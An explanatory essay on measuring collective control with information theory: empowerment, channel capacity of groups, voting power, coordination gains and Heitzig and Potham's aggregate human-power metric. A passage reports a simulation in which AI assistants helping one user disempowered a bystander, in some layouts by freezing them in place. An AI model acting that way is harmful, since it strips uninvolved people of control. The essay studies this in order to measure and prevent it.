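# Coordination costs and the gap between individual influence and collective control

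## What one person, a sum of people and a group can control

Collective control is a group's ability to settle shared outcomes on purpose, such as who governs a town, whether a river stays clean, or which side of the road everyone drives on. Each member's actions affect these outcomes a little, but the group can use those small effects only if the actions fit together. A coordination cost is whatever people must put into communication, attention, bargaining or enforcement to make them fit. Because of these costs, people who each have some influence may still be unable to control much together. Measuring the gap between individual influence and collective control requires a unit and a few definitions, most of which come from telegraph and telephone engineering.

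### Bits and channels

The unit is the bit, the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, as Shannon (1948) explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. N relays store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible positions and the base-2 logarithm of 2^N is N. Because of the logarithm, each extra relay adds only one bit even though it doubles the number of positions. This additivity makes it tempting to add up people in the same way.

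A channel is any link from an input to an output, whether a telegraph line or a light switch. Call the input A, for action, and the output R, for result. The mutual information I(A;R) is the number of bits that R reveals about A on average. One can also compute it from the other end, as the uncertainty about the result minus whatever uncertainty remains once the action is known. Channel capacity is the largest value this can take:

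C = max I(A;R)

The maximum is over all the probabilities with which someone might choose each action A, while the link between A and R stays fixed. Capacity therefore depends only on that link, not on how well people use it.

Noise lowers a line's capacity by more than the share of digits it corrupts. Shannon imagined a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1 in 100 of them wrong. Only 919 bits a second get through, rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and identifying them would take another 81 bits a second. If the noise is so bad that the received digit has nothing to do with the one sent, the capacity is zero, even though half the digits still come out right, as they would if the receiver flipped a coin.

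Shannon also gave "reliably" an exact meaning. With suitable coding, a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, but not at any rate above it. When there is noise, this guarantee requires many uses of the channel, and a single election provides only one. Without noise, it holds even for a single use, and capacity depends only on the number of distinguishable results.

### Empowerment

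Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied this to creatures acting in the world in *Empowerment* (2005). They defined an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity from a sequence of its actions to what it senses afterwards. They wanted a general-purpose drive for animals and robots that have no particular task, and they summed it up as keeping one's options open. An agent may not sense everything it affects, but early work assumed an agent that sees the whole state of the world, as Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). Under that assumption, empowerment is the capacity from an agent's actions to the later state of the world, which is the sense that matters for populations.

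In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field. Someone on an endless grid who can step in any of four directions has 2 bits of empowerment if she knows which square she is on, because her four moves lead to four predictable places. If she has no idea where she is, she cannot predict where any move will put her, so she has 0 bits. Knowing more about the starting state can raise empowerment and never lowers it.

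Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so someone who sits still all day may have a great deal of it. It also depends on which results one counts as different. Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand or the right is one result if only the page counts, and two if the feel of the hands counts as well. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which extends the measure to groups, builds this choice into the formula as a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. The choice matters a lot for a population. A country's citizens have an enormous number of bits of empowerment if every private purchase and remark counts, but very few if the only result counted is which party holds office.

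### Two people, two switches

Ann and Ben share a house, and each has one switch. Suppose first that each switch works a separate lamp. Each person can turn one lamp on or off, which is 1 bit of control, so their individual control adds up to 2 bits. The pair also controls 2 bits, because the two lamps have four possible states and the base-2 logarithm of four is 2. The two totals match because neither lamp depends on both people.

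The switches could instead be at opposite ends of a hallway, with a single lamp between them that changes whenever anyone flips either switch. If Ben leaves his switch alone and Ann knows its position, she can choose whether the lamp is on or off, so she controls 1 bit. The same is true with their roles reversed. The sum is again 2 bits, but the lamp has only two states and holds 1 bit, so the sum counts the same bit twice.

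Adding people makes the overcount worse. According to *New Bounds for the Capacity Region of the Finite-State Multiple Access Channel* (2008), for channels of this type with any number of senders, the senders' combined rate cannot exceed what the single output holds, less the noise. In a hallway with a thousand switches and one lamp, the individual amounts would add up to 1,000 bits, but the lamp would hold only 1. The residents can share that bit. Ann can have all of it while Ben keeps still, or they can take alternate evenings and average half a bit each. Engineers call several senders with a common receiver a multiple-access channel, and *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) treats this trade-off between the senders as central to the problem.

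So far each person has known where the other's switch stood. Now suppose Ben sets his by tossing a coin every evening and Ann cannot see it. Whatever she does, the lamp is on half the time. Her uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit before she acts and 1 bit after, so her capacity is zero. If Ann also sets her switch at random and unseen, Ben has zero capacity too, and neither of them controls the lamp, because each person's switch acts as noise for the other. If Ben disturbs his switch on only one evening in a hundred, Ann keeps 0.919 bits per evening, the same as on Shannon's telegraph line. If he disturbs it on one evening in ten, she keeps about 0.53.

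But the wiring has not changed, so the two switch positions together still determine whether the lamp is on, and the pair as a unit still has 1 bit of control. The sum of the two individuals' control was 2 bits when each could see the other's switch, and it is 0 when neither can. Anyone who reports such a sum therefore has to state what they assumed about everyone else.

### Summed, uncoordinated and joint capacity

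*Summed capacity* is the total found by measuring each person separately and adding the results. The other two quantities treat the group's actions together. *Uncoordinated capacity* is the most information the group's actions can convey to the outcome when members choose independently. *Joint capacity* is the same quantity when the group can coordinate with no coordination cost, as if one person chose all the actions. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv define both in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, where they call the uncoordinated one "total capacity". For two people, both are the maximum of I(A,B;R), where A and B are their actions and R is the outcome. The maximum is taken only over independent choices for uncoordinated capacity, and over every possible pattern of choices for joint capacity. Those patterns include the independent choices, so uncoordinated capacity can never exceed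 joint capacity.

In both of their houses, Ann and Ben can control as much by choosing independently as by coordinating. This is not true of a third kind of wiring, adapted from an example by Capdepuy and colleagues. The lamp is on when both switches are up and off when both are down, and when the switches disagree it is on or off at random. If Ann and Ben always match, they control the full bit. If they choose independently, they control at most half a bit, because their switches disagree half the time.

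| Wiring | Summed capacity | Uncoordinated capacity | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps, one switch each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One hallway lamp, each person knows the other's fixed switch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One hallway lamp, the other's switch random and unseen | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One lamp that turns random when the switches disagree, each person knows the other's fixed switch | 0.64 | 0.5 | 1 |

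In the last row, the summed capacity is too high for a pair that cannot coordinate and too low for a pair that can. A standard discount would not correct this, because the wiring determines whether the sum is too high or too low.

### From capacity to usable control

Joint capacity measures what people could control together if coordinating took no effort. Suppose Ann and Ben are at opposite ends of the dark hallway. Both want light, and they flip their switches at the same moment. The two flips cancel out and the hallway stays dark, even though Ann and Ben have 1 bit of joint capacity and want the same thing. *Usable collective control* is the set of outcomes a population can reliably bring about on purpose, given its members' actual communication, attention and incentives.

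The gap between capacity and success is clearest for a single person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) considers one human with a robot assistant, and compares empowerment with a measure based on the probability that the human would reach each goal on a list if she tried. Success requires a minimum capacity. For example, someone who can get light or dark for certain, whichever she wants, must have at least 1 bit. But high capacity does not guarantee success. A person can have unlimited capacity over things that matter to none of her goals. Someone could also rewire her controls so that every attempt produces the wrong result, and an observer could still work out from that result what she wanted. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, illustrates the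 problem with a remote control for the universe that has no indication of what the buttons do.

These traps are constructed, so they may not represent ordinary situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran simulations in random one-step environments that excluded both traps. Their measures tended to rise and fall together, but agreed on which state was best only about half the time. Capacity is best read as an upper limit on usable control, and often a high one.

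Ann and Ben both want light, but in a population it may be unclear whose purpose counts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has no defined seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and it treats control at that scale as the collective capacity to set and reset goals. A country has to settle on something like a goal before anyone can ask whether it reached it, and settling on one also takes coordination.

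The costs that separate joint capacity from usable control have three sources, which call for different remedies:

- **Communication.** Ann and Ben both want light, but neither knows what the other is about to do. A word down the hallway would settle it. The word may have a cost of its own, though: where a signal has to travel through the same environment people are trying to control, Capdepuy and colleagues note, it uses up some of the bandwidth. If Ann can signal only by blinking the lamp, the lamp is not lighting the hallway in the meantime.

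- **Attention.** Ann has called out, and Ben was not listening, or he has forty switches to keep track of and this is one of them. The message is available and nobody has the time to take it in.

- **Incentives.** Ben heard perfectly well. He prefers the dark, or he would like light but would rather Ann got up to see to it. Leaving a shared effort to others while enjoying the result is free riding, and a louder voice does nothing about it.

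In practice the three tangle. Following public affairs takes attention, for instance, and that is an effort people can leave to their neighbours.

### What is in dispute

The practical demand for a numerical measure of control comes largely from work on artificial intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gradually erode human influence over economies, cultures and states, and calls for ways to detect and quantify the loss. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, finds no widely accepted metrics for this loss and proposes tracking which coalitions can decide an outcome. People influence institutions largely in groups, so a measure that works only for individuals would miss much of what these proposals are meant to track.

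There are two main views on how to build such a measure. One is to measure each person's power and then aggregate it, which shows who has power and who lacks it. The other is to measure the group as a single unit, because only that accounts for the hallway lamp.

Another dispute is over what keeps groups below their potential. One view is that incentives are the main barrier, so people who can talk freely will still fail whenever each does better by leaving the work to others. Another is that the main barrier is communication, so even people who want the same thing will fall short, because each acts on different information and sharing all of it takes too much effort. A more optimistic view is that simple institutions, such as a convention, a vote or a leader, already recover most of what is lost, leaving only a small gap.

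Evidence can help decide between these views, particularly evidence on whether larger groups act together less well than small ones, and on how much of what a public wants can be expressed in a ballot and taken in by those who govern, whose attention is limited. The fall in the price of communication over recent decades is a natural test, because if difficulty communicating was what limited publics' control, they should have more of it now than they used to. AI agents that can read, negotiate and vote on people's behalf may soon provide a harder test.

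## The case for building a population measure from individual power

Suppose a third housemate, Cara, moves in with Ann and Ben, and the three settle household questions by majority vote. Then Ann starts deciding everything alone. The household can still answer yes or no to each question, so its joint capacity remains 1 bit. But Ben and Cara have lost their say, and only a measure that scores each person separately shows this. That is the main argument for starting with individuals, which means working out what each person can bring about given how everyone else behaves, and then combining the scores.

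People can lose control in this way without anyone intending it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an AI assistant that helped one person get around boxes and walls on a small grid, while a bystander pursued goals of their own. They trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to guess the user's goal and help with it. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the empowerment-raising assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do, and the goal-guessing assistant did so in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander in place.

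Yang and colleagues also tested an obvious remedy, an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's empowerment, on 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Counting everyone therefore helps, but someone still has to decide how much a bit of one person's empowerment is worth relative to a bit of another's.

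### Scoring one person

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure that addresses this, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a revised version from axioms. Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to pursue human power as an objective, so they need a single number for a whole population. Their AI considers every goal a person might have instead of trying to learn what people want. A goal here is a set of states of the world that the person would like.

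For each goal, they calculate how likely the person would be to reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. They call this goal-attainment capability and write it as C, which from here on does not mean channel capacity. C is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the average C one step later, multiplied by a factor slightly below 1. The calculation uses a model of how the person really behaves, including her mistakes, and of how everyone else behaves. Since the AI does not know other people's goals either, it averages over all the goals they might have.

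A person's individual power, I, combines her capabilities across all her possible goals:

I = log2 Σ C^ζ

If she can reach any one of k goals immediately and for certain, this is log2 k, the same as her empowerment. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose which of two coins to toss, with a different prize on each of the four faces, can reach any given prize with probability ½, so she has log2(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

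The score can also be negative if only the final outcomes count as goals. When Ben sets his hallway switch at random without Ann seeing it, she has a half chance of getting what she wants, whether that is light or dark. Her score is log2(2 × ¼) = −1 bit, whereas her channel capacity is 0. Heitzig and Potham interpret a score like this to mean that chance holds the power instead of the person.

Unlike channel capacity, the score accounts for limited attention. Imagine someone who is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option. With 19 options, she picks correctly 53% of the time and scores 2.4 bits, the highest score she can get with any number of options. With 1,000 options, she picks correctly only 2% of the time, and her score drops to −1.4 bits. Her empowerment, which assumes perfect choices, would rise to about 10 bits.

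### Why goals matter

An example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues shows how large the gap between capacity and success can be. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls respond to her. If the robot activates a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals, she can flip one switch or none at each step. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits of capacity, but she can reach none of her goals. If the robot activates the useful controls instead, she can reach every goal for certain, but her capacity is only 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximised her capacity would activate the switches.

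They also proved a chain of inequalities that connects the two kinds of measure:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by her actual actions ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the number of bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If she usually gets what she wants, the observer can guess her goal from the result, so high individual power guarantees some goal revelation. Her goal affects the world only through her actions, so the result cannot reveal more about her goal than it does about her actions. Empowerment is the most the result could reveal about her actions, across every way she might act, so goal revelation cannot exceed it.

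None of these guarantees holds in reverse. Capacity can be high with no revelation, as on the switch board, and there can be revelation without success when the controls are rewired. In an example with two goals, someone who succeeds 90% of the time reveals 0.9 bits, and swapping her controls doesn't change that figure. The gaps were smaller in the researchers' random environments, which have neither problem. Capacity there averaged 0.59 bits, revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27.

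Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a floor that an analyst could compute from the records of a deployed system. Let p be the share of attempts in which people reach the goal they are pursuing, and q the share in which they would reach it by chance. Goal revelation is then at least

p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With eight equally likely goals, a success rate p of 80% and a chance rate q of 12.5%, this comes to about 1.7 of a possible 3 bits. People who succeed less often than chance also get a positive number, so the analyst has to check that p is above q.

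### Combining the scores

To get from individuals to a population, Heitzig and Potham begin with an axiom they call Individualism: the population's power, P, depends only on the individual scores. They add that it must not matter whose score is whose, that P must rise whenever anyone's score rises, and that adding an infinitely powerful person must leave P unchanged. They also require P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. Together with some more technical axioms, these lead to one formula:

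P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people. Someone with little power adds a large amount to it and someone with a lot of power adds almost nothing, and P is high when the sum is small. The number ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the weak. With ξ = 1, here is how P treats two people who have 4 bits between them:

| Individual power | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
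| 4 and 0 | 4 | −0.09 |

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit each and one drops to 0, no gain for the other can make up for it. But this protection is fairly weak in a larger group. If three people have 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If one of them drops to 0 and the other two become extremely powerful, P rises to almost 0, so an AI maximising P would accept the trade. According to the 2026 paper, protecting someone's last bit against gains by k others requires 2^ξ to be at least k + 1. ξ = 10 is therefore enough for 1,023 others, and covering everyone else on Earth would take about 33.

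P is also not a total, even though it is measured in bits. Every additional person with finite power lowers it, so a thousand people with 1 bit each have a P of about −9, and a million have about −19. Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of negative values as aggregate disempowerment. P suits their purpose, since an AI should not be able to score well by making a few people very powerful. But P cannot be used to tell whether a country controls more than a village.

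There is little experimental evidence for P so far. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot to raise the power of a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. This supports the individual score, but the experiment involved only one person, so it did not test the rule for combining people's scores.

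### How other people enter each score

Defenders of Individualism have a good reply to the obvious objection that adding up Ann's and Ben's control over a shared hallway lamp counts the same bit twice. They point out that each person's score already accounts for how others are expected to behave. If Ann and Ben act at the same moment and neither knows the other's wishes, neither can predict the lamp, so each scores −1 bit. If each has a separate lamp, both score 1 bit.

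Individual scores also capture some of the benefit of coordination, without a separate measure of the group. If Ann and Ben agree to take alternate evenings, each can count on getting their way every other night, and both scores rise. Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour can include social norms like this one, so a population with good conventions will have higher individual scores than one without them.

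The individual scores leave out what people could achieve if they wanted the same thing. Suppose a gate opens only when Ann and Ben both push. Ann can always keep it shut, but when she wants it open, Ben wants the same only half the time. Her score is log2(1 + ¼) ≈ 0.32 bits, and so is his. If they shared a goal, they could either open the gate or keep it shut, so their score as a pair would be 1 bit.

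Heitzig and Potham mention a possible fix in a footnote. One could define a collective power for any group of people, based on how well it could attain collective goals, and compute P from all these scores instead of only the individual ones. This would drop the Individualism axiom and be hard to carry out. Three people form 7 groups, counting each person alone, and 30 people form more than a billion. Each score would also require a model of how well the group's members can coordinate, which is the question at issue.

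### Other people as interference

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also uses channel capacity, but it models other people's actions as noise that interferes with the signal an agent's actions send to its own future state. Each agent has limited effort to divide among the ways it could act, and the calculation puts most of it where the agent's effect is strongest relative to the noise. Since this changes the noise for everyone else, the calculation updates each agent in turn until none could gain by changing alone, a state known as a Nash equilibrium. An agent's empowerment is its channel capacity at that equilibrium.

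The researchers applied this to a simulated flock of 125 agents. Each moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards its neighbours' heading, but could also steer. The measure counted only an agent's control over its own heading. When the agents only followed their neighbours, the flock soon moved in one direction and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent steered to keep its own empowerment high, the average stayed much higher, but the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

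A bird in a tight flock has little control over its own heading, but a flock that agrees on a direction can go somewhere together, which it couldn't do if it were split into two opposing streams. Raising everyone's individual score removed that ability. This result depends on what the measure counted. If each agent's empowerment had included where the whole flock ended up, agreement might not have appeared to reduce empowerment so much.

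### A vote of three

Majority voting is a good test of any measure built from individuals, because the calculation is short and the right answer for the group is clear. When Ann, Ben and Cara vote on a yes-or-no question, their three votes determine the outcome, and the outcome holds 1 bit. Summed capacity, by contrast, depends on what one assumes about the other two voters:

- **The others are split.** Ann's vote decides the outcome, so she has 1 bit. Making the same assumption for Ben and Cara gives a sum of 3 bits.
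- **The others agree.** Ann's vote changes nothing, so she has 0 bits, and the sum is 0.
- **The others vote at random.** The outcome matches Ann's vote three times out of four. Her capacity is 1 − H(¼) ≈ 0.19 bits, where H(¼) ≈ 0.81 is the uncertainty in an event with a probability of one in four. The sum is about 0.57 bits.

The sum of 3 bits cannot describe any actual vote. If the result is two to one, each winner is pivotal because the other two voters disagree, but the loser is not pivotal because the other two agree. The sum for a known set of votes is therefore 2 bits after a two-to-one result and 0 after a unanimous one, so it is never 1 bit.

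How many bits a vote is worth depends on what the voter knows, and the gap between the possible answers grows with the number of voters. Diskin and Koppel (2010), in *Voting power*, distinguish a voter's control, the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everyone else has voted, from informativeness, the uncertainty removed by that one vote alone. When everyone votes at random, control in bits equals the chance of being pivotal, which *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives as roughly √(2/(πn)) for an odd number n of voters. Informativeness is the channel capacity of a voter who cannot see the other votes, as in the last item above.

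| Voters | Control per person | Sum of control | Informativeness per person | Sum of informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.044 | 0.49 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 8.0 | 0.0046 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0008 | 798 | 0.0000005 | 0.46 |

The sum of control keeps growing, roughly as √(2n/π). It is also the expected number of pivotal voters, as *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) notes. The sum of informativeness levels off because, when the chance of being pivotal is a small number q, the capacity of one vote is about q²/(2 ln 2). Substituting √(2/πn) for q and multiplying by n voters gives

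n × (2/πn) / (2 ln 2) = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.46 bits

So for the same million voters and the same 1-bit outcome, the sum is 798 bits if each voter knows how everyone else voted and 0.46 bits if nobody does. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes a related effect under a different voting rule, where one voter has a lot of power if she can see the other votes and none if she cannot. As with the hallway lamp, the sum can overstate or understate what the group controls, but with a million voters the error can be hundreds of times larger.

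Random voting is a poor assumption. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested it against US and European election results and rejected it because it predicts too many close results in large electorates. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n, rather than 1/√n. For example, if a party's share of the vote typically varies by 5 percentage points around one half, the chance in an electorate of a million is about 1 in 125,000, whereas random voting implies 1 in 1,250. With that variation, the voters' chances would sum to about 8 in a large electorate of any size, and the sum of their capacities would shrink towards zero as the electorate grew.

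Real voters also influence each other, so a measure has to separate causing a result from predicting it. A typical voter's ballot may be a good predictor of who won without having affected the result. *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2008) therefore defines a person's influence as the probability that the outcome would have changed if she had voted the other way, including through any effect on other people's votes. An opinion leader's score can then include the votes she changes by persuading others.

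Heitzig and Potham's P avoids the problems of a plain sum and gives a sensible answer for the household. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, P is −1.42 when the three housemates vote and −2.17 when Ann decides alone, so it reflects a loss that joint capacity doesn't measure. But for larger groups, the same formulas strangely give people more power when someone fixes the result in advance than when they vote. With a fixed result, everyone's individual score is 0, because one of the two possible goals is certain and the other is impossible. Each person's score is −0.08 in a majority vote among five people, and it approaches −1 in a very large electorate, the same as for a coin toss.

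This happens because the formula rewards reliability and treats every voter's wishes as an independent coin toss, so a large election looks like pure chance. Choosing a ζ closer to 1 only moves the problem to larger electorates. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extension that might help more, in which the AI gradually learns which goals people actually hold and weights them accordingly. A vote could then score higher than a result fixed against the majority's wishes.

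## The case for measuring the group as a whole

When Ann, Ben and Cara vote at random on a yes-or-no question, Ann's vote alone reveals 0.19 bits about the result. Someone who already knows Ann's vote learns another 0.31 bits from Ben's, and then another 0.5 bits from Cara's. These add up to 1 bit, which is what the household controls. But the three votes have equal weight, so Cara's share is more than twice Ann's only because her vote was added last.

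Averaging over all six possible orders gives each housemate a third of a bit. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but calculating it requires first knowing what each pair controls and what all three control together. On this view, influence over a shared outcome belongs to combinations of actions, and individual shares are at best derived from what those combinations control.

### Several senders, one environment

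Capdepuy and colleagues developed this view in 2012 using the multiple-access channel, an engineering model of several senders with one receiver. Two agents act at the same moment, and the next state of the environment depends on both actions. Any information either agent puts into the world must pass through that state, which makes it a bottleneck. Their model is very simple, with a single time step, a fixed starting state, and two agents who both see the result perfectly.

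Capdepuy and colleagues sort environments into three classes, according to what coordination adds:

- **Non-interfering.** Each agent affects a separate part of the world, like two people with a lamp each. Coordination cannot raise capacity. It can only lower the amount of information sent, because people who match their actions use fewer of the possible combinations.

- **Weakly interfering.** The hallway lamp with a switch at each end belongs here. The pair controls 1 bit whether or not it coordinates, but a shared signal about whose turn it is stops each person's switch from acting as noise for the other. Coordination therefore helps the individuals without raising the total.

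- **Strongly interfering.** Joint capacity is higher than uncoordinated capacity, so the pair can do things together that it cannot do by choosing independently.

The case for a group measure rests mostly on strong interference.

### The lamp that needs agreement

The simplest example of strong interference is the lamp that follows the two switches when they match and turns on or off at random when they differ. Capdepuy and colleagues call this a "totalistic" channel because only the number of raised switches matters. The household vote works the same way when Cara tosses a coin to choose her vote. Ann and Ben win if they agree, and otherwise the coin decides.

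When Ben's switch is down and Ann knows it, the lamp is certain to be off if she leaves her switch down, and is on half the time if she raises it. She reaches her capacity by raising it on 40% of evenings. The lamp is then on 20% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The coin accounts for 0.40 of those bits, since it adds a full bit on the 40% of evenings when she raises her switch. The remaining 0.32 bits are Ann's capacity. Ben's is the same, so their summed capacity is 0.64 bits.

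The same calculation works for the pair. The lamp holds 1 bit, and the coin accounts for half of it if the two choose independently and none of it if they always match.

There are also cases in between. Capdepuy and colleagues measure coordination by the mutual information between the two actions, meaning the number of bits that Ann's action reveals about Ben's. Suppose each switch is still up half the time, but the two match more often than chance:

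| How often they match | Coordination (bits) | Control over the lamp (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The first 0.19 bits of coordination add as much control as the remaining 0.81 bits. Communication engineers exploit a similarly large early gain with a "cooperation facilitator", which passes a few bits between senders.

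The table also shows that the gain in control can be larger than the coordination that produced it, which surprised Capdepuy and colleagues. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 bits of control with only 0.03 bits of coordination. They found that this can happen even at full capacity. Their example is the binary erasure channel, which works like a display showing how many of two switches are up. If Ann and Ben choose independently, the display shows 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which gives 1.5 bits. If they coordinate, they can make all three numbers equally likely, which gives log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. They gain 0.085 bits from 0.082 bits of coordination.

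Capdepuy and colleagues could not explain the effect, and guessed that the shared information somehow counts twice. For the display, the gain comes from two changes. Matching more often reduces the variety of the pair's actions from 2 bits to 1.918, a loss of 0.082. Whenever exactly one switch is up, the display does not show which one, which wastes 1 bit. Ann and Ben now differ a third of the time instead of half, so the average waste falls from 0.5 bits to 0.333, a saving of 0.167. The net gain is 0.085 bits.

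### How much coordination can add

In ordinary physical situations the gain may be small. Capdepuy and colleagues put two agents on a row of tiles, where they move at the same time and cannot share a tile. If both step into the same empty tile, chance decides who gets it. The result is the position of both agents:

| Starting position | Left or right only, either capacity | Option to stay added, uncoordinated | Option to stay added, joint |
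|---|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One tile between them | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two tiles between them | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

With one tile between them and three moves each, the agents have nine combinations of moves. Eight of these lead to different arrangements, and the ninth sends both agents into the gap. A coordinated pair avoids the ninth and controls log2 8 = 3 bits. An independent pair has to either risk it or move into the gap less often. The option to stand still gives each agent more freedom and, when the agents are close together, makes coordination useful for the first time. But coordination adds only about 0.08 bits, or 3%.

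Capdepuy and colleagues also looked for the largest possible gain from coordination. They computed capacity with and without coordination for about 1.5 million channels with two agents, two actions each and four possible results. Coordination never more than doubled capacity, and they found no exception when they searched channels with other numbers of actions and results. If this held for every channel, an analyst who knew a group's uncoordinated capacity would know that its joint capacity was at most twice as large.

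It does not hold everywhere. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. It uses channels built from games in which players answer questions without talking to each other. The channel transmits the questions clearly if the players win and produces random output if they lose.

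Suppose Ann and Ben each pick a number from 1 to 1,000 and guess the number the other has picked. If both guesses are right, a screen shows the two numbers they picked. Otherwise, it shows two random ones. If Ann and Ben plan together, they always guess right and can put any of a million combinations on the screen, so as a pair they control 19.9 bits. If they choose independently, they cannot control much more than 2 bits, because the more numbers each person uses, the less often the other guesses correctly.

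That game is contrived, but large groups produce big gaps without a special design. In an election where a million people vote at random, a thousand of them voting independently control about 0.0005 bits between them. If the same thousand agree to vote the same way, their side wins about 84% of the time, which gives them 0.37 bits, or 800 times as much. Under the more realistic assumption that a party's share typically varies by 5 percentage points, both figures are far smaller, but the thousand still control about 1,000 times as much when they vote together as when they vote independently.

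The information in a small nudge grows with the square of its size. A thousand matching votes make a nudge a thousand times as large as one vote does, so they carry a million times as many bits, while a thousand independent votes carry only a thousand times as many. In a large population, whether people act together can therefore matter far more than how much influence each person has, and adding up individual capacities leaves out almost all of this effect.

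The gap is also hard to measure in practice. Joint capacity is fairly easy to compute once the channel is known, because standard methods reliably find the maximum. Uncoordinated capacity is much harder, because the search is restricted to independent choices and can get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Seshadri and colleagues cite a proof that computing it precisely is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every channel. They found a faster method for two senders, but a population has many more. An analyst may therefore be able to compute only joint capacity, which can overstate the control a group has without coordination.

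### Whose control is it?

People often coordinate by following a shared signal, such as a calendar, a broadcast or an instruction from a leader. Suppose a radio presenter tosses a coin every evening, and Ann and Ben both raise their switches when it lands heads. They always match, so the lamp carries a full bit. But anyone who heard the broadcast already knows whether the lamp is on, so Ann and Ben have added no information of their own.

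Capdepuy and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let C be the shared signal, and count only the information that the actions A and B add to the result R for someone who already knows C:

max I(A,B;R | C) = uncoordinated capacity

This is because, once the signal is known, any variation left in Ann's actions is independent of the variation in Ben's. For each value of the signal they are an uncoordinated pair, and an average over such pairs cannot exceed the best pair's result. In the lamp example, Ann and Ben can ignore the radio and contribute 0.5 bits of their own, or follow it completely and contribute none.

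This weakens the case for joint capacity as a measure of a population's power. If Ann and Ben choose the signal together over dinner, they control the coordinated bit. If they obey a signal chosen by an employer or a broadcaster, their joint capacity is still 1 bit, but someone else controls it. The same is true of the thousand united voters if a party leader tells them how to vote.

Following someone else's signal can still serve the group. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives the example of ants carrying a load, where one ant that briefly knows the way can redirect the team through a maze that no ant could solve alone. It matters little which ant steers, because they all want to get home. Who steers a human population usually does matter, so a measure of the group as a whole also needs some account of who chooses the signals.

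### Joint empowerment in machine learning

Researchers have used joint capacity as a target when training groups of artificial agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) calls it *joint empowerment* and defines it as the channel capacity from all the agents' actions to the next state of the world. The paper describes this as the collective empowerment of the agents seen as a single organism. Joint empowerment is at least as large as any one agent's own empowerment, because the others could always hold still.

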